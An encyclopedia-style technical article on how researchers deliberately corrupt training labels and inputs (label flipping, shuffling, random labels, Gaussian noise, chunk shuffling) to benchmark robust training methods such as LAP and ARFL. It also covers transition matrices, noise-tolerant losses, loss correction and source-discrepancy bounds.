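# Synthetic data corruption in tests of robust training: label flipping, label shuffling, random labels, Gaussian input noise and chunk shuffling

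## What the corruptions are and how corrupted sources are built

Synthetic data corruption means deliberately damaging clean training data to test how a machine-learning method handles data of uncertain quality. An experimenter takes a dataset whose labels are broadly correct, corrupts a known part of it by a simple rule, trains a model on the result and measures its accuracy on uncorrupted examples. Some standard rules change only the labels, and others change only the inputs. Researchers use them to study labelling errors, data pooled from several hospitals or websites, and federated learning, in which many devices (the "clients") train one shared model without handing over their data.

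### Training, loss and the clean test set

In supervised training, a model learns from examples that each pair an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. The input may be a picture, a heart recording or a film review. The label is the answer the model should give, and in classification it is one of a fixed list of K classes. CIFAR-10, an image dataset used throughout this research, has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, and 50,000 of the pictures are for training.

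The loss measures how far the model's output is from the recorded label. Classification usually uses −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. This loss is close to zero when p is near one and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The loss depends on the recorded label even when that label is wrong, so a model that recognises a cat in a picture labelled "dog" gets a high loss.

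Training proceeds in mini-batches, small groups of perhaps 128 examples. The program computes the average loss on one group, changes the parameters slightly, and moves on to the next. A full pass through the data is called an epoch. Training usually takes many epochs, which gives the network many chances to memorise a wrong label.

The test set consists of examples held out from training. Experimenters leave it clean because they want a model that classifies the images correctly, and a corrupted test set would give a higher score to one that reproduces the corruption. Whether the test set is clean or corrupted can change which method ranks higher. *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called LAP (Loss Adapted Plasticity). In the paper's run on ImageNet, a large image collection, ordinary training beat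 LAP on held-out images with corrupted labels but lost to it on clean ones.

Real unreliable data come without a list of their errors. Experimenters who corrupt the data themselves know exactly which examples are wrong, can vary the amount of corruption, and can train the same model on the uncorrupted copy as a control. Other groups can also repeat the test. The *Simulating Corruptions* module of the software library biquality-learn provides ready-made corruption functions so that benchmarks are reproducible and follow a common standard. Synthetic corruption is sometimes needed because the available data are too good. This was the case when Capstick and colleagues tested LAP on PTB-XL, a set of 21,837 heart recordings that divides naturally into 12 sources because 12 nurses labelled it, so they had to add errors.

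Calling the starting data "clean" is still an assumption. On a set of film reviews, another method did better than LAP even without added corruption, and Capstick and colleagues suspect that the reviews already contained labelling errors, spread evenly over the sources.

### Building a corrupted source

A source is a group of training examples with one origin, such as a hospital, an annotator, a website or a client device. A corrupted source is one in which the experimenter has damaged some or all of the examples. Experimenters build corrupted sources as follows, with the CIFAR-10 settings of Capstick and colleagues as the example.

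1. Split the training data into sources that do not overlap. They divide the images at random into ten equal groups, so that the sources are alike before the damage.
2. Choose which sources to corrupt. They take four of the ten.
3. Set the noise rate within each chosen source, meaning the share of its examples to which the corruption applies. In their main comparison it is 100%.
4. Apply the operation to that share of the examples.
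5. Train on all the sources together. LAP receives the source of every example, but no information about which sources are bad.
6. Measure accuracy on the clean test set, and repeat the whole procedure with new random draws. They run it ten times.

This procedure produces two noise rates, one within each corrupted source and one over the whole training set. When four of ten sources are fully corrupted, the first rate is 100% and the second is 40%. For the heart recordings, when four of the 12 sources are noisy, the experimenters give them rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They first bring all sources to the same size, so the overall rate is about 21%.

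Grouping examples by source matters because an example's source can help predict whether it is corrupted. Capstick and colleagues illustrate this with ten equal sources, one of which has half of its examples corrupted while the other nine have none. A method that ignores the source can only assign every example a 5% chance of being corrupted. A method that knows the source and has learned each source's noise rate can assign 50% to examples from the bad source and zero to the rest. If every source has the same noise rate, knowing the source gives no advantage.

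Some datasets are already divided into sources, as with the 12 nurses. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) introduced the method ARFL in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*. They treat each writer in a handwriting collection and each speaking role in Shakespeare as one client, and these clients differ from one another before any corruption. For CIFAR-10 they create 100 similar clients. They then corrupt all the data of 30% or 50% of the clients.

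Li and colleagues also illustrate the harm with a small example in which three clients supply data for a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. If random noise shifts one client's inputs, or if all of that client's labels are set to class 1, the learned line moves away from the true one.

### Six operations on one batch

*Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023) gives a general typology of training data corruption. Most tests of source-based methods use far fewer types, and six operations cover most of those. The example here is a batch of six pictures: three of cats, two of dogs and one of a ship. After corruption, picture i has label y′ᵢ and input x′ᵢ.

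**Random labels.** Each example gets a label that the experimenter draws independently, with equal chances, from all the classes:

y′ᵢ = uᵢ, with uᵢ uniform on {1, …, K}

The draw includes the true class, so some labels stay correct by chance. The images are unchanged, but the class counts vary, and in a batch as imbalanced as this one they tend to become more equal.

**Label shuffling.** The labels change places among the examples of a batch or source:

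y′ᵢ = y_π(i), with π a random permutation of the examples

The batch still has three "cat" labels, two "dog" labels and one "ship" label, but which picture gets which label is now random. The damage depends on the mix of classes in the batch. Shuffling the labels in a batch of six cats would change nothing.

**Single-label flipping.** Every example in the batch or source gets one and the same label:

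y′ᵢ = c for every i, with a single draw of c

Giving all six pictures the label c breaks the pairing between pictures and labels and also changes the class counts. If c is "dog", the two dogs keep their correct labels and the other four pictures are wrongly labelled "dog".

The table shows one possible outcome of each operation at a noise rate of 100%. Its last two columns show the other meanings of "label flipping", described below.

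| Picture | True label | Random labels | Label shuffling | Single-label flipping | Class flipping | Symmetric flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | ship | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | ship |
| 3 | cat | dog | ship | dog | dog | dog |
| 4 | dog | ship | cat | dog | ship | cat |
| 5 | dog | dog | dog | dog | ship | ship |
| 6 | ship | dog | cat | dog | cat | cat |
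| Cats / dogs / ships | 3 / 2 / 1 | 1 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Labels still correct | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why the noise rate and the share of wrong labels are separate quantities. All five operations were applied to every example, but in three of the columns a third of the labels were still correct.

The remaining operations change the pictures and leave the label column unchanged. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, suppose picture 1 is a row of four pixels with brightness values 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The same operations apply to the other five pictures, each with its own random draws.

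**Added Gaussian noise.** The experimenter adds to each pixel a random number from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, with every entry of εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

With σ = 1, the four draws might be −0.5, 1.1, 0.3 and −1.4, and picture 1 becomes 0.4, 1.8, 0.5, −1.3. The average brightness of a large picture hardly changes, because the draws cancel out, but the values become more spread out. Fine detail is lost first, while large shapes can remain visible because they cover many pixels and the noise partly averages out across them.

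**Input replacement.** The experimenter discards the picture and keeps only the noise:

x′ᵢ = εᵢ

Picture 1 is now −0.5, 1.1, 0.3, −1.4, and its label is still "cat". The class counts are unchanged, but nothing of the original picture remains. The LAP paper describes this operation as a special case of a source with missing data.

**Chunk shuffling.** The experimenter cuts the input into blocks B₁, …, B_k and puts them back in random order:

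x′ᵢ = (B_π(1), …, B_π(k)), with π a random permutation of the blocks

With two blocks of two pixels, picture 1 becomes 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.7. Shuffling keeps every pixel value, so the picture's mean, spread and histogram are unchanged. It also keeps the detail inside each block, so 0.9 is still next to 0.7. It destroys the arrangement of the blocks and the continuity across their edges. The severity depends on the number of blocks. A photograph with its two halves swapped is easy to recognise, whereas shuffling blocks of a single pixel preserves only the histogram.

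None of the six operations depends on what a picture shows. A blurry photo of a cat that could pass for a dog is no more likely to get the wrong label than a clear one. Noise that does depend on the example is called instance-dependent noise, and Capstick and colleagues state that they assume there is none in their setting.

### Three meanings of "label flipping"

In the ARFL and LAP papers, label flipping means single-label flipping, which gives every example in a group the same label. Many other papers use the term for class flipping, which gives all corrupted examples of one class the same wrong label. In the table, cats are labelled as dogs, dogs as ships and ships as cats. Class flipping imitates consistent labelling errors, such as an annotator mistaking one species for another.

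In the third meaning, each corrupted example's label is independently replaced with one of the K − 1 other classes, all equally likely. Symmetric flipping is a convenient name for this. It resembles random labels, but the draw excludes the true class, so it produces more wrong labels at the same noise rate.

A transition matrix specifies each type of flipping exactly. Each row gives the probabilities of the recorded labels for one true class. With three classes (cat, dog and ship) and a noise rate of 40%, symmetric flipping keeps the label "cat" with probability 0.6 and changes it to "dog" or "ship" with probability 0.2 each. Class flipping also keeps "cat" with probability 0.6, but changes it to "dog" with probability 0.4 and never to "ship". When single-label flipping labels an entire source "dog", every row has a 1 under "dog" and zeros elsewhere.

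A single paper can use "label flipping" in more than one sense. Capstick and colleagues use "batch label flip" for the single-label operation on images. To illustrate LAP's settings, they also generate artificial points in two classes and add noise by "randomly flipping labels", at levels from 0 to 1.0 in five sources. They describe simulated human error in the heart recordings as label flipping too. With two classes, flipping a label ordinarily means swapping it for the other class. At a noise level of 1.0, such a swap makes every label in the source wrong, and a model could recover the truth by inverting its answers. Single-label flipping of the same source would leave one class entirely correct, and inverting the answers would not help. Readers therefore need to know which operation the experimenters used before comparing a "100% label flipping" result with another paper's.

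### How the list took shape

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) introduced this list of corruptions in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*. They used 37,322 animal photographs and 85 yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the animal is black. They divided 30,000 of the photographs into 60 groups of 500 and kept the remaining 7,322 for testing. One random group served as a trusted reference set, and the other 59 were the sources. The number of corrupted sources rose in steps from none to all 59.

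The experiments used six corruptions. "Label bias" changed every label in a corrupted source to class 1, and "shuffled labels" permuted the labels separately within each source. A pretrained network had summarised each photograph as 100 numbers, and "shuffled features" applied a given permutation to these numbers for all samples. The last three corruptions damaged the photographs before the network processed them: a heavy blur, "dead pixels" (a random 30% of the pixels set to pure black or white), and swapped red and blue colour channels.

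ARFL moved the problem to federated learning and used part of Konstantinov and Lampert's theory. Li and colleagues test three corruptions. Their label shuffling is the 2019 operation with clients in place of sources. Their label flipping is label bias, except that the common label is a random class for each corrupted client instead of always class 1. With ten classes, this means different corrupted clients pull the model in different directions. The third corruption, Gaussian noise, is new. They scale the pixels to lie between 0 and 1, add noise that they write as N(0, 0.7), and normalise the result to the same range. If 0.7 is the variance, as that notation conventionally implies, the standard deviation is about 0.84, nearly the full range from black to white. Gaussian noise can't be added to text, so for Shakespeare they shuffle a random half of the characters instead.

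*Loss Adapted Plasticity in Deep Neural Networks* (Capstick, Palermo and Barnaghi, 2022), the first version of the LAP paper, credits three of its corruptions to ARFL and adds random labels, input replacement and chunk shuffling. An undamaged control, called "original data", brings the total to seven conditions. The paper now has a different title and an additional author, and its latest revision is from February 2025.

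| Corruption | Konstantinov and Lampert | ARFL | LAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-label flipping | always class 1 | one random class per client | one label drawn from the batch |
| Label shuffling | within a source | within a client | within a batch |
| Random labels | no | no | yes |
| Rearranged input | 100 summary features | characters, text only | chunks of the input |
| Added Gaussian noise | no | N(0, 0.7), then renormalised | mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
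| Input replacement | no | no | yes |
| Blur, dead pixels, swapped colours | yes | no | no |

Corruptions with the same name can differ. In their ImageNet experiment, Capstick and colleagues produce input noise by adding random whole numbers between −64 and 64 to pixel values that run from 0 to 255. This noise is uniform instead of Gaussian, and it changes no pixel by more than about a quarter of the scale. For the film reviews, they shuffle the words. Their regression task on house prices has no classes, so a "random label" there is a random number between the lowest and highest prices in the training set.

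The word "batch" is the least certain part of the LAP definitions, because Capstick and colleagues do not define it and it could mean a mini-batch or a whole source. The two meanings give very different results for single-label flipping. A CIFAR-10 source holds about 5,000 images. If the operation works on mini-batches of 128, about 40 labels are drawn for the source, and most or all of the ten classes will appear among its false labels. If it works on the whole source, all 5,000 images carry one label, and a class used as the false label for one source goes from about 3,000 images in the six clean sources to about 8,000 in the training set.

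One of their additional experiments, which divides CIFAR-10 into 50,000 sources of one image each, helps to decide between the readings. Within such a source, shuffling changes nothing, and a label drawn from a batch of one is the label already there. But LAP reached only 65.7% accuracy under label shuffling and 65.4% under single-label flipping, against 70.3% on the original data, so they must have applied the corruptions to groups larger than a source. This fits the mini-batch reading, although they may instead have corrupted larger groups first and divided them afterwards.

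### The methods under test

A robust loss replaces the usual loss with one that wrong labels influence less. People can design these losses by hand or search for them automatically. *Searching for Robustness* (Gao, Gouk and Hospedales, 2021) uses an evolutionary algorithm for the search.

Loss correction adjusts the usual loss with a transition matrix. The goal is for training on the recorded labels to produce the same model as training on the true labels. This requires knowing the matrix or having a good estimate of it.

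Small-loss selection trains mainly on the examples that the model currently fits best, on the assumption that their labels are correct. Patel and Sastry (2023) point out that such methods are sensitive to the loss threshold below which an example is trusted. They also note that these methods often require the noise rate, which practitioners seldom know.

Source weighting sets each source's influence according to its estimated reliability. Konstantinov and Lampert estimate reliability by comparing each source with a trusted reference set. ARFL and LAP reduce the influence of sources whose loss stays high relative to the others, without using a reference set.

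Robust aggregation works on the models or updates that clients send back instead of on their data. The server combines them using a median or a similar rule to limit the effect of a few bad ones. Li and colleagues compare ARFL with two such methods. One is Multi-Krum, and the other uses the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' parameters.

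## Theory of label corruption

Robust losses and loss correction are based on a mathematical description of how labels are corrupted. In the simplest version, each recorded label is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the true class. This assumption is enough to work out how much noise a model can tolerate in principle, and to explain why two corruptions with the same noise rate can differ greatly in difficulty.

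### Transition matrices and the true share of wrong labels

In the transition matrix T, the entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of class i has the recorded label j. The table compares random labels with the two kinds of flipping at a noise rate of 40%. Each cell lists the probabilities of the recorded labels "cat", "dog" and "ship", in that order.

| True class | Random labels | Symmetric flipping | Class flipping |
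|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 |
| dog | 0.13, 0.73, 0.13 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 |
| ship | 0.13, 0.13, 0.73 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.40, 0, 0.60 |

For K classes and a noise rate r, the entries are:

- random labels: Tᵢᵢ = 1 − r + r/K, and Tᵢⱼ = r/K for every other class j
- symmetric flipping: Tᵢᵢ = 1 − r, and Tᵢⱼ = r/(K − 1) for every other class j
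- class flipping: Tᵢᵢ = 1 − r, Tᵢⱼ = r for one fixed class j, and zero for the rest

With random labels, the extra r/K on the diagonal makes the share of wrong labels lower than the noise rate r. The share is r(K − 1)/K, which for two classes is half the noise rate. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a tenth of the redrawn labels are right by chance, so 36% of all labels are wrong. At a noise rate of 100%, 90% are wrong.

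Papers differ on whether a randomly drawn replacement label may be the true class. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, exclude the true class and call the noise symmetric or uniform. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, include it and also call the noise uniform. At a stated rate of 60% with ten classes, the first definition makes 60% of the labels wrong and the second 54%. Shuffling can also leave an example with its true label. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, permute the labels of a fraction of the training set and count such examples as permuted.

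Class flipping can produce a larger gap between the stated noise rate and the share of all labels that are wrong. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, flip labels in only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: trucks become automobiles, birds become airplanes, deer become horses, cats become dogs, and dogs become cats. Their 60% noise rate applies within those five classes, so about 30% of all labels are wrong.

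### When the most frequent label is still the true one

Suppose an experimenter puts many copies of one unambiguous cat picture through the corruption. A model that learns the most frequent recorded label for this picture will get it right as long as "cat" beats every other label. Under symmetric flipping, "cat" has probability 1 − r and each other label has r/(K − 1). The condition is therefore:

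1 − r > r/(K − 1), which is the same as r < (K − 1)/K

With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the other nine, the true label remains the most common as long as the noise rate r is below 90%. Class flipping sends all the errors to one other class, so the condition becomes 1 − r > r, and the threshold falls to 50% for any number of classes. With random labels, the true label remains the most common at any noise rate below 100%.

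Equal noise rates are therefore not equally hard to train on. With ten classes and 60% noise, symmetric flipping leaves 40% of cat images labelled "cat" and gives each other label 6.7%, while class flipping labels 60% of them "dog" and leaves only 40% labelled "cat". The results of Patrini and colleagues fit this calculation. Their 14-layer network, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss −log p, scored 87.8% on clean CIFAR-10, 83.7% when symmetric flipping made 20% of the labels wrong, and 57.6% with class flipping at 60%. A model that learned the most frequent label for every class would fail on the five affected classes and could score at most 50%. These CIFAR-10 figures come from single runs, but the accuracy of a smaller network on handwritten digits, averaged over five runs, fell similarly, from 97.9% to 53.0%.

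The size of the correct label's lead also matters below the threshold, because real training sets are finite. Suppose a model in effect picks the most common label among 11 near-identical cat pictures at a noise rate of 40%. Under class flipping, it picks "cat" about 75% of the time. Under symmetric flipping with ten classes, it picks "cat" about 98% of the time, because the wrong labels are split among nine classes.

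The difference between symmetric flipping and class flipping is larger for ambiguous pictures. Below the threshold rate, symmetric flipping shrinks the gaps between the class probabilities but keeps their order, so the most likely class stays the most likely. Class flipping can change the order at rates well below 50%. For example, a blurry picture might be a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4. If 20% of cats are relabeled "dog" and dogs keep their labels, the recorded label is "dog" with probability 0.52.

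### Same error rate, different dependence

A transition matrix describes one example at a time, so it does not capture dependence between examples. Three of the operations on LAP's list show how much this dependence can matter when each is applied to a whole mini-batch of, for example, 128 pictures, each equally likely to belong to any of ten classes.

Label shuffling gives a picture its own label back with probability 1/128. Otherwise the picture receives another picture's label, which matches its class one time in ten. The chance that its label is correct is:

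1/128 + (127/128) × 1/10 ≈ 0.107

Single-label flipping gives each picture the same chance of a correct label as shuffling does, provided the common label comes from a randomly chosen picture in the batch. The chosen picture is the one being labeled with probability 1/128. Otherwise it is a different picture, whose class matches with probability 0.1. Under random labels, the chance of a correct label is exactly 0.1. The expected number of correct labels in the batch is therefore 13.7 under shuffling or single-label flipping and 12.8 under random labels.

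Over many batches, all three operations also spread the wrong labels evenly across the other nine classes. Their transition matrices are therefore nearly the same, and a theory based on those matrices predicts nearly the same result for all three. If a method's accuracy differs clearly between shuffling and single-label flipping, the difference must come from dependence between labels within a batch.

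Dependence between the labels in a batch affects the class counts. If a batch of 128 images from ten classes holds 13 cats, shuffling leaves 13 "cat" labels. Random labels produce 12.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4, and single-label flipping produces either 128 or none. These counts affect each training step, because the average cross-entropy gradient for a class's output score depends on the difference between the predicted share of that class and its share of the labels. For a model that gives every class 10%, a shuffled batch produces average gradients close to zero for all classes. A flipped batch pushes every prediction towards the same class, and the next flipped batch will probably push towards a different one.

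When label errors are correlated across whole sources, their effects on training may never cancel out. Suppose an experimenter divides CIFAR-10 into ten equal sources and labels everything in six of them "dog". Of every 100 cat pictures, 60 are labeled "dog" and 40 "cat". "Dog" also outnumbers the correct label by 60 to 40 in every other class except dogs, so a model that learned the most frequent label for each class would answer "dog" every time and score 10%.

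The outcome changes if each of the six sources independently draws one label for all its examples. If the six labels are all different and none is "cat", each wrong label appears at most ten times, compared with 40 correct labels. For a wrong label to outnumber the correct one, five of the six sources would have to draw the same class, which happens about once in 1,800 tries. If the experimenter draws a label for every example separately, the expected count is 46 for "cat" and 6 for each other class. All three versions corrupt 60% of the examples. The first matches Konstantinov and Lampert's label bias, and the second matches ARFL's label flipping.

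### Losses that tolerate label noise

Some losses have the same best model whether the labels are clean or noisy. Ghosh and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this, extending a two-class result from *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014). They call a loss L symmetric if, for any prediction p, its values over all K possible labels add up to the same constant C:

L(p, 1) + L(p, 2) + … + L(p, K) = C

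This is a property of the loss and has nothing to do with whether the noise is symmetric. Let R be a model's expected loss on clean labels. Under symmetric flipping, the true label counts with weight 1 − r, and the other labels, whose losses add up to C minus the loss on the true label, share the weight r equally. The expected loss on noisy labels is:

(1 − r)R + r/(K − 1) × (C − R) = rC/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1))R

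The first term is the same for every model. The factor in front of R is positive whenever r < (K − 1)/K, the threshold derived above. A model with a lower clean loss therefore also has a lower noisy loss, so the same model minimizes both. The proof holds for any data distribution and doesn't require knowing the value of r.

The mean absolute error satisfies the condition. For a recorded label y it equals 2 − 2p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to that label, so its sum over all K labels is 2K − 2 for every prediction. Cross-entropy does not satisfy the condition, because the sum of −log p over the labels depends on the prediction. With ten classes, the sum is 23.0 for a model that gives every class 10%, and 61.2 for one that gives a single class 99% and divides the rest equally. Under cross-entropy, wrong labels therefore penalise confident predictions, including correct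 ones.

A model trained with a loss that fails the condition can still give correct answers. With unlimited data, a flexible model trained with cross-entropy learns the probabilities of the recorded labels. For a cat picture at 40% symmetric flipping, it learns 60% for "cat" and 4.4% for each other class, so its top answer is still right. Patrini and colleagues point out that flexible models should therefore need no correction in principle, but that even mild symmetric noise can reduce simple linear models to roughly random guessing. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee is stronger because it also holds for linear models.

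The theorem concerns the expected loss, which can be known exactly only with unlimited data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that with finite data, the extra error still shrinks to zero as the training set grows, provided the set of candidate models is limited in complexity. Their bound on this error is 1/(1 − rK/(K − 1)) times the noise-free bound. With ten classes, this factor is 3 at a noise rate of 60% and 9 at 80%.

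In their 2017 experiments on handwritten digits, 60% symmetric flipping reduced accuracy from about 99% to 98.0% with the mean absolute error and to 58.9% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the same noise rate reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 53.3% with the mean absolute error and to 30.8% with cross-entropy. The mean absolute error, the tolerant loss, still lost about 25 points on CIFAR-10, although under the theorem this noise rate leaves the best model unchanged.

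One reason is that the mean absolute error is hard to train with. The size of its gradient with respect to the recorded label's output score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that label. For cross-entropy, the size is 1 − p. When p is 0.001, the cross-entropy gradient is therefore close to its maximum, while the mean absolute error's gradient is close to zero. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it also slows learning from difficult pictures that are correctly labelled.

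Ghosh and colleagues need more assumptions for class flipping. The true label must have the highest probability in each row of T, the loss must have fixed bounds, and the best model must have zero loss on clean data. They call the last assumption restrictive, but the mean absolute error also beat cross-entropy in their tests with class-dependent noise.

Later theory relaxes the symmetry condition, which requires the sum of a loss over all labels to be the same for every prediction. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) introduces a "variation ratio", which limits how much this sum can change between predictions. A smaller ratio gives a tighter bound on the extra error. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, study asymmetric losses, a wider family that includes symmetric losses as a special case. The sum of an asymmetric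 loss may vary, as long as the best prediction for any weighted mixture of labels is full confidence in the label with the most weight.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a general method for making ordinary losses symmetric. One construction that Hu and Ma study subtracts τ times the average loss on the other K − 1 labels from the loss on the recorded label. If τ = 1, the new losses for the K labels add up to zero for every prediction, so the symmetry condition holds. With cross-entropy, however, the new loss falls without limit as the predicted probability of any other class approaches zero, so the starting loss needs to be chosen carefully.

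All of these refinements keep the basic requirement. The bounds in *Variation-Bounded Loss* assume a rate below 1 − 1/K for symmetric flipping, and for other noise they assume that the true label is the most likely one for every input. Hu and Ma also assume that clean labels dominate.

*Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (2024) bounds how well any method can learn from noisy labels. The proof separates two kinds of input. On the first kind, the recorded label carries no information about the true one, so with K classes any learner's average error is at least 1 − 1/K in the worst case, the same as guessing. On the second kind, the recorded labels preserve enough of the true class's lead over the other classes, a property the paper calls relative signal strength, and the problem reduces to ordinary learning from the noisy data. This supports the subtitle's advice to train on the labels as they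 are, but only where enough of the lead survives, which it does not when class flipping exceeds 50%.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Knowing the transition matrix makes it possible to learn even when most labels are wrong. Patrini and colleagues do this with forward correction, which converts the model's prediction about the true class into a prediction about the recorded label before computing the loss:

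probability of recorded label j = T₁ⱼp₁ + T₂ⱼp₂ + … + T_Kⱼp_K

Under the class-flipping matrix in the table above, a cat picture might be labelled "dog" while a model gives 98% to "cat" and 1% each to "dog" and "ship". Ordinary cross-entropy is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6, a heavy penalty for a correct answer. With forward correction, the predicted chance of the label "dog" is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.398, and the loss is about 0.92. Because 40% of cats are expected to have this label, the corrected loss does little to push the model away from "cat".

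Patrini and colleagues prove that the model that minimises the corrected loss on noisy labels also minimises the ordinary loss on clean ones. The proof requires the matrix T to be known and invertible, a suitable loss such as cross-entropy, and a sufficiently flexible model. They also study backward correction, which multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of T. The result, averaged over the label noise, equals the clean loss, but the inverse can greatly magnify small fluctuations in the losses.

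Having an inverse is a different condition from staying below the 50% threshold. Completely swapping two classes makes every label wrong, but T still has an inverse, so the correction recovers the true classes. Replacing every label with a random one, or giving every example the same label, makes all the rows of T equal. No correction can undo either, because the recorded label no longer depends on the true class. In the 60% class-flipping test on CIFAR-10, forward correction with the known matrix raised accuracy from 57.6% to 84.5%, close to the 87.8% the network reached on clean labels.

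Users of real data seldom know T. Patrini and colleagues estimate it by training a network on the noisy labels. Then, for each class i, they find the image to which the network assigns label i with the highest probability, and use the network's predicted probabilities for that image as row i of T. (In most experiments they use the 97th percentile instead of the maximum.) The estimate is correct if each class has some "perfect examples" that belong to it with certainty, the search finds them, and the network models the noisy labels accurately.

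When flipping exceeds 50%, the search can find the wrong pictures. If cats and dogs swap labels 60% of the time, the pictures most likely to have the label "cat" are dogs. The estimated matrix then assigns the dogs' probabilities to cats, and the correction reinforces the swap. This would explain much of the loss of accuracy with estimated matrices. At 60% on CIFAR-10, where only cats and dogs swap in both directions, accuracy with the estimate was 74.8%. On CIFAR-100, Patrini and colleagues flipped every class into the next within its group. Accuracy was 68.4% with the known matrix and 15.9% with the estimate, slightly below the 17.1% without correction.

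Training a network and its matrix together raises a related problem. *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues, 2014) adds the matrix to the network as a final layer. The noisy labels determine only the combined effect of the network and the matrix. The network could learn the noise itself while the matrix stays at the identity, and infinitely many other ways of splitting the effect between them would fit equally well. Sukhbaatar and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the noise into the matrix. On photographs of house numbers, their method worked at noise rates of up to about 70%, compared with 30% for an ordinary network.

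A small trusted set solves the problem more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues train a network on the noisy labels, apply it to trusted pictures of each class and average the predicted label probabilities to obtain that class's row. On CIFAR-10 with 5% trusted data, they measured the area under the error curve over noise rates from 0 to 100%, where lower is better. Under random labels, their method scored 9.0 and forward correction with Patrini and colleagues' estimate scored 9.1. Under class flipping, their method scored 6.6 and forward correction scored 38.6. About half of the flipping rates in that test were above 50%, where the classes can't be identified from the noisy labels alone.

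Both approaches normally use one matrix for the whole dataset. If four of ten sources have random labels and the others are clean, the matrix is the same as for 40% random labels spread over all the sources. Loss correction with this matrix therefore can't benefit from information about which source an example came from.

### The discrepancy between a source and trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert measure the reliability of whole sources, without a transition matrix. Let εᵢ(h) be the expected loss of a classifier h on source i, and ε_T(h) its expected loss on the trusted data. The discrepancy of the source is the largest difference between the two over all classifiers in a chosen class H:

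dᵢ = max over h in H of |εᵢ(h) − ε_T(h)|

Strictly, the discrepancy is the supremum of the differences, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. It is large if some classifier does well on one distribution and badly on the other.

Now suppose that source i receives a weight αᵢ and has mᵢ examples, that the weights add up to 1, and that the loss never exceeds M. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier ĥ with the lowest weighted training loss satisfies:

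ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + 4 Σ αᵢRᵢ + 2 Σ αᵢdᵢ + 6 √(M² log(4/δ)/2) √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

Here h\* is the best classifier in H for the trusted distribution. Rᵢ measures how well the class H can fit pure noise on source i, and it is larger for more flexible classes. The third term penalizes relying on sources that differ from the trusted data. The last term penalizes relying on too few examples and is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to its size.

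Their algorithm estimates the discrepancies and chooses the weights that minimise Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ). A very large λ weights all the data equally, while a λ near zero puts all the weight on the source closest to the reference set. They choose λ by cross-validation on the trusted data.

The discrepancy is easy to calculate for two equally common classes, 0 and 1, when H includes the perfect classifier, the one that is always wrong and the two that always give the same answer. The loss is the share of wrong answers.

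- **Shuffled labels.** The labels no longer depend on the inputs, so every classifier has an error of 1/2 on the source. The perfect classifier has zero error on trusted data, and the discrepancy is 1/2.
- **A single label, class 1.** The perfect classifier is wrong on half of the source and on none of the trusted data. Always answering "1" reverses these figures. No classifier produces a larger difference, so the discrepancy is again 1/2.
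- **Inverted labels.** The perfect classifier is wrong on the whole source and right on all the trusted data, which gives a discrepancy of 1.

Shuffling and single-label flipping therefore contribute equally to the bound, but they can have very different effects on a model trained on all the data. The table shows the case where six of ten equal sources are corrupted. The last column gives the error of a model that learns the most frequent recorded label for each picture.

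| Corruption of six sources | Discrepancy | Labels of 100 class-0 pictures: right / wrong | Labels of 100 class-1 pictures: right / wrong | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 1/2 | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 0% |
| Single label, class 1 | 1/2 | 40 / 60 | 100 / 0 | 50% |
| Inverted labels | 1 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 | 100% |

With equal weights, the third term of the bound is 2 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.6 for both shuffling and single-label flipping. This term alone exceeds the 0.5 error of a coin toss, so the bound gives no useful guarantee in either case, even though training on the shuffled data could succeed completely. The discrepancy measures how far each source is from the truth, but not whether the sources' errors point in the same direction.

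Konstantinov and Lampert's own comparisons are consistent with the difference in the table. With 10 of 59 sources corrupted, their method did significantly better than training on all the data for 61 of the 85 animal attributes under single-label flipping, but for only four under shuffling.

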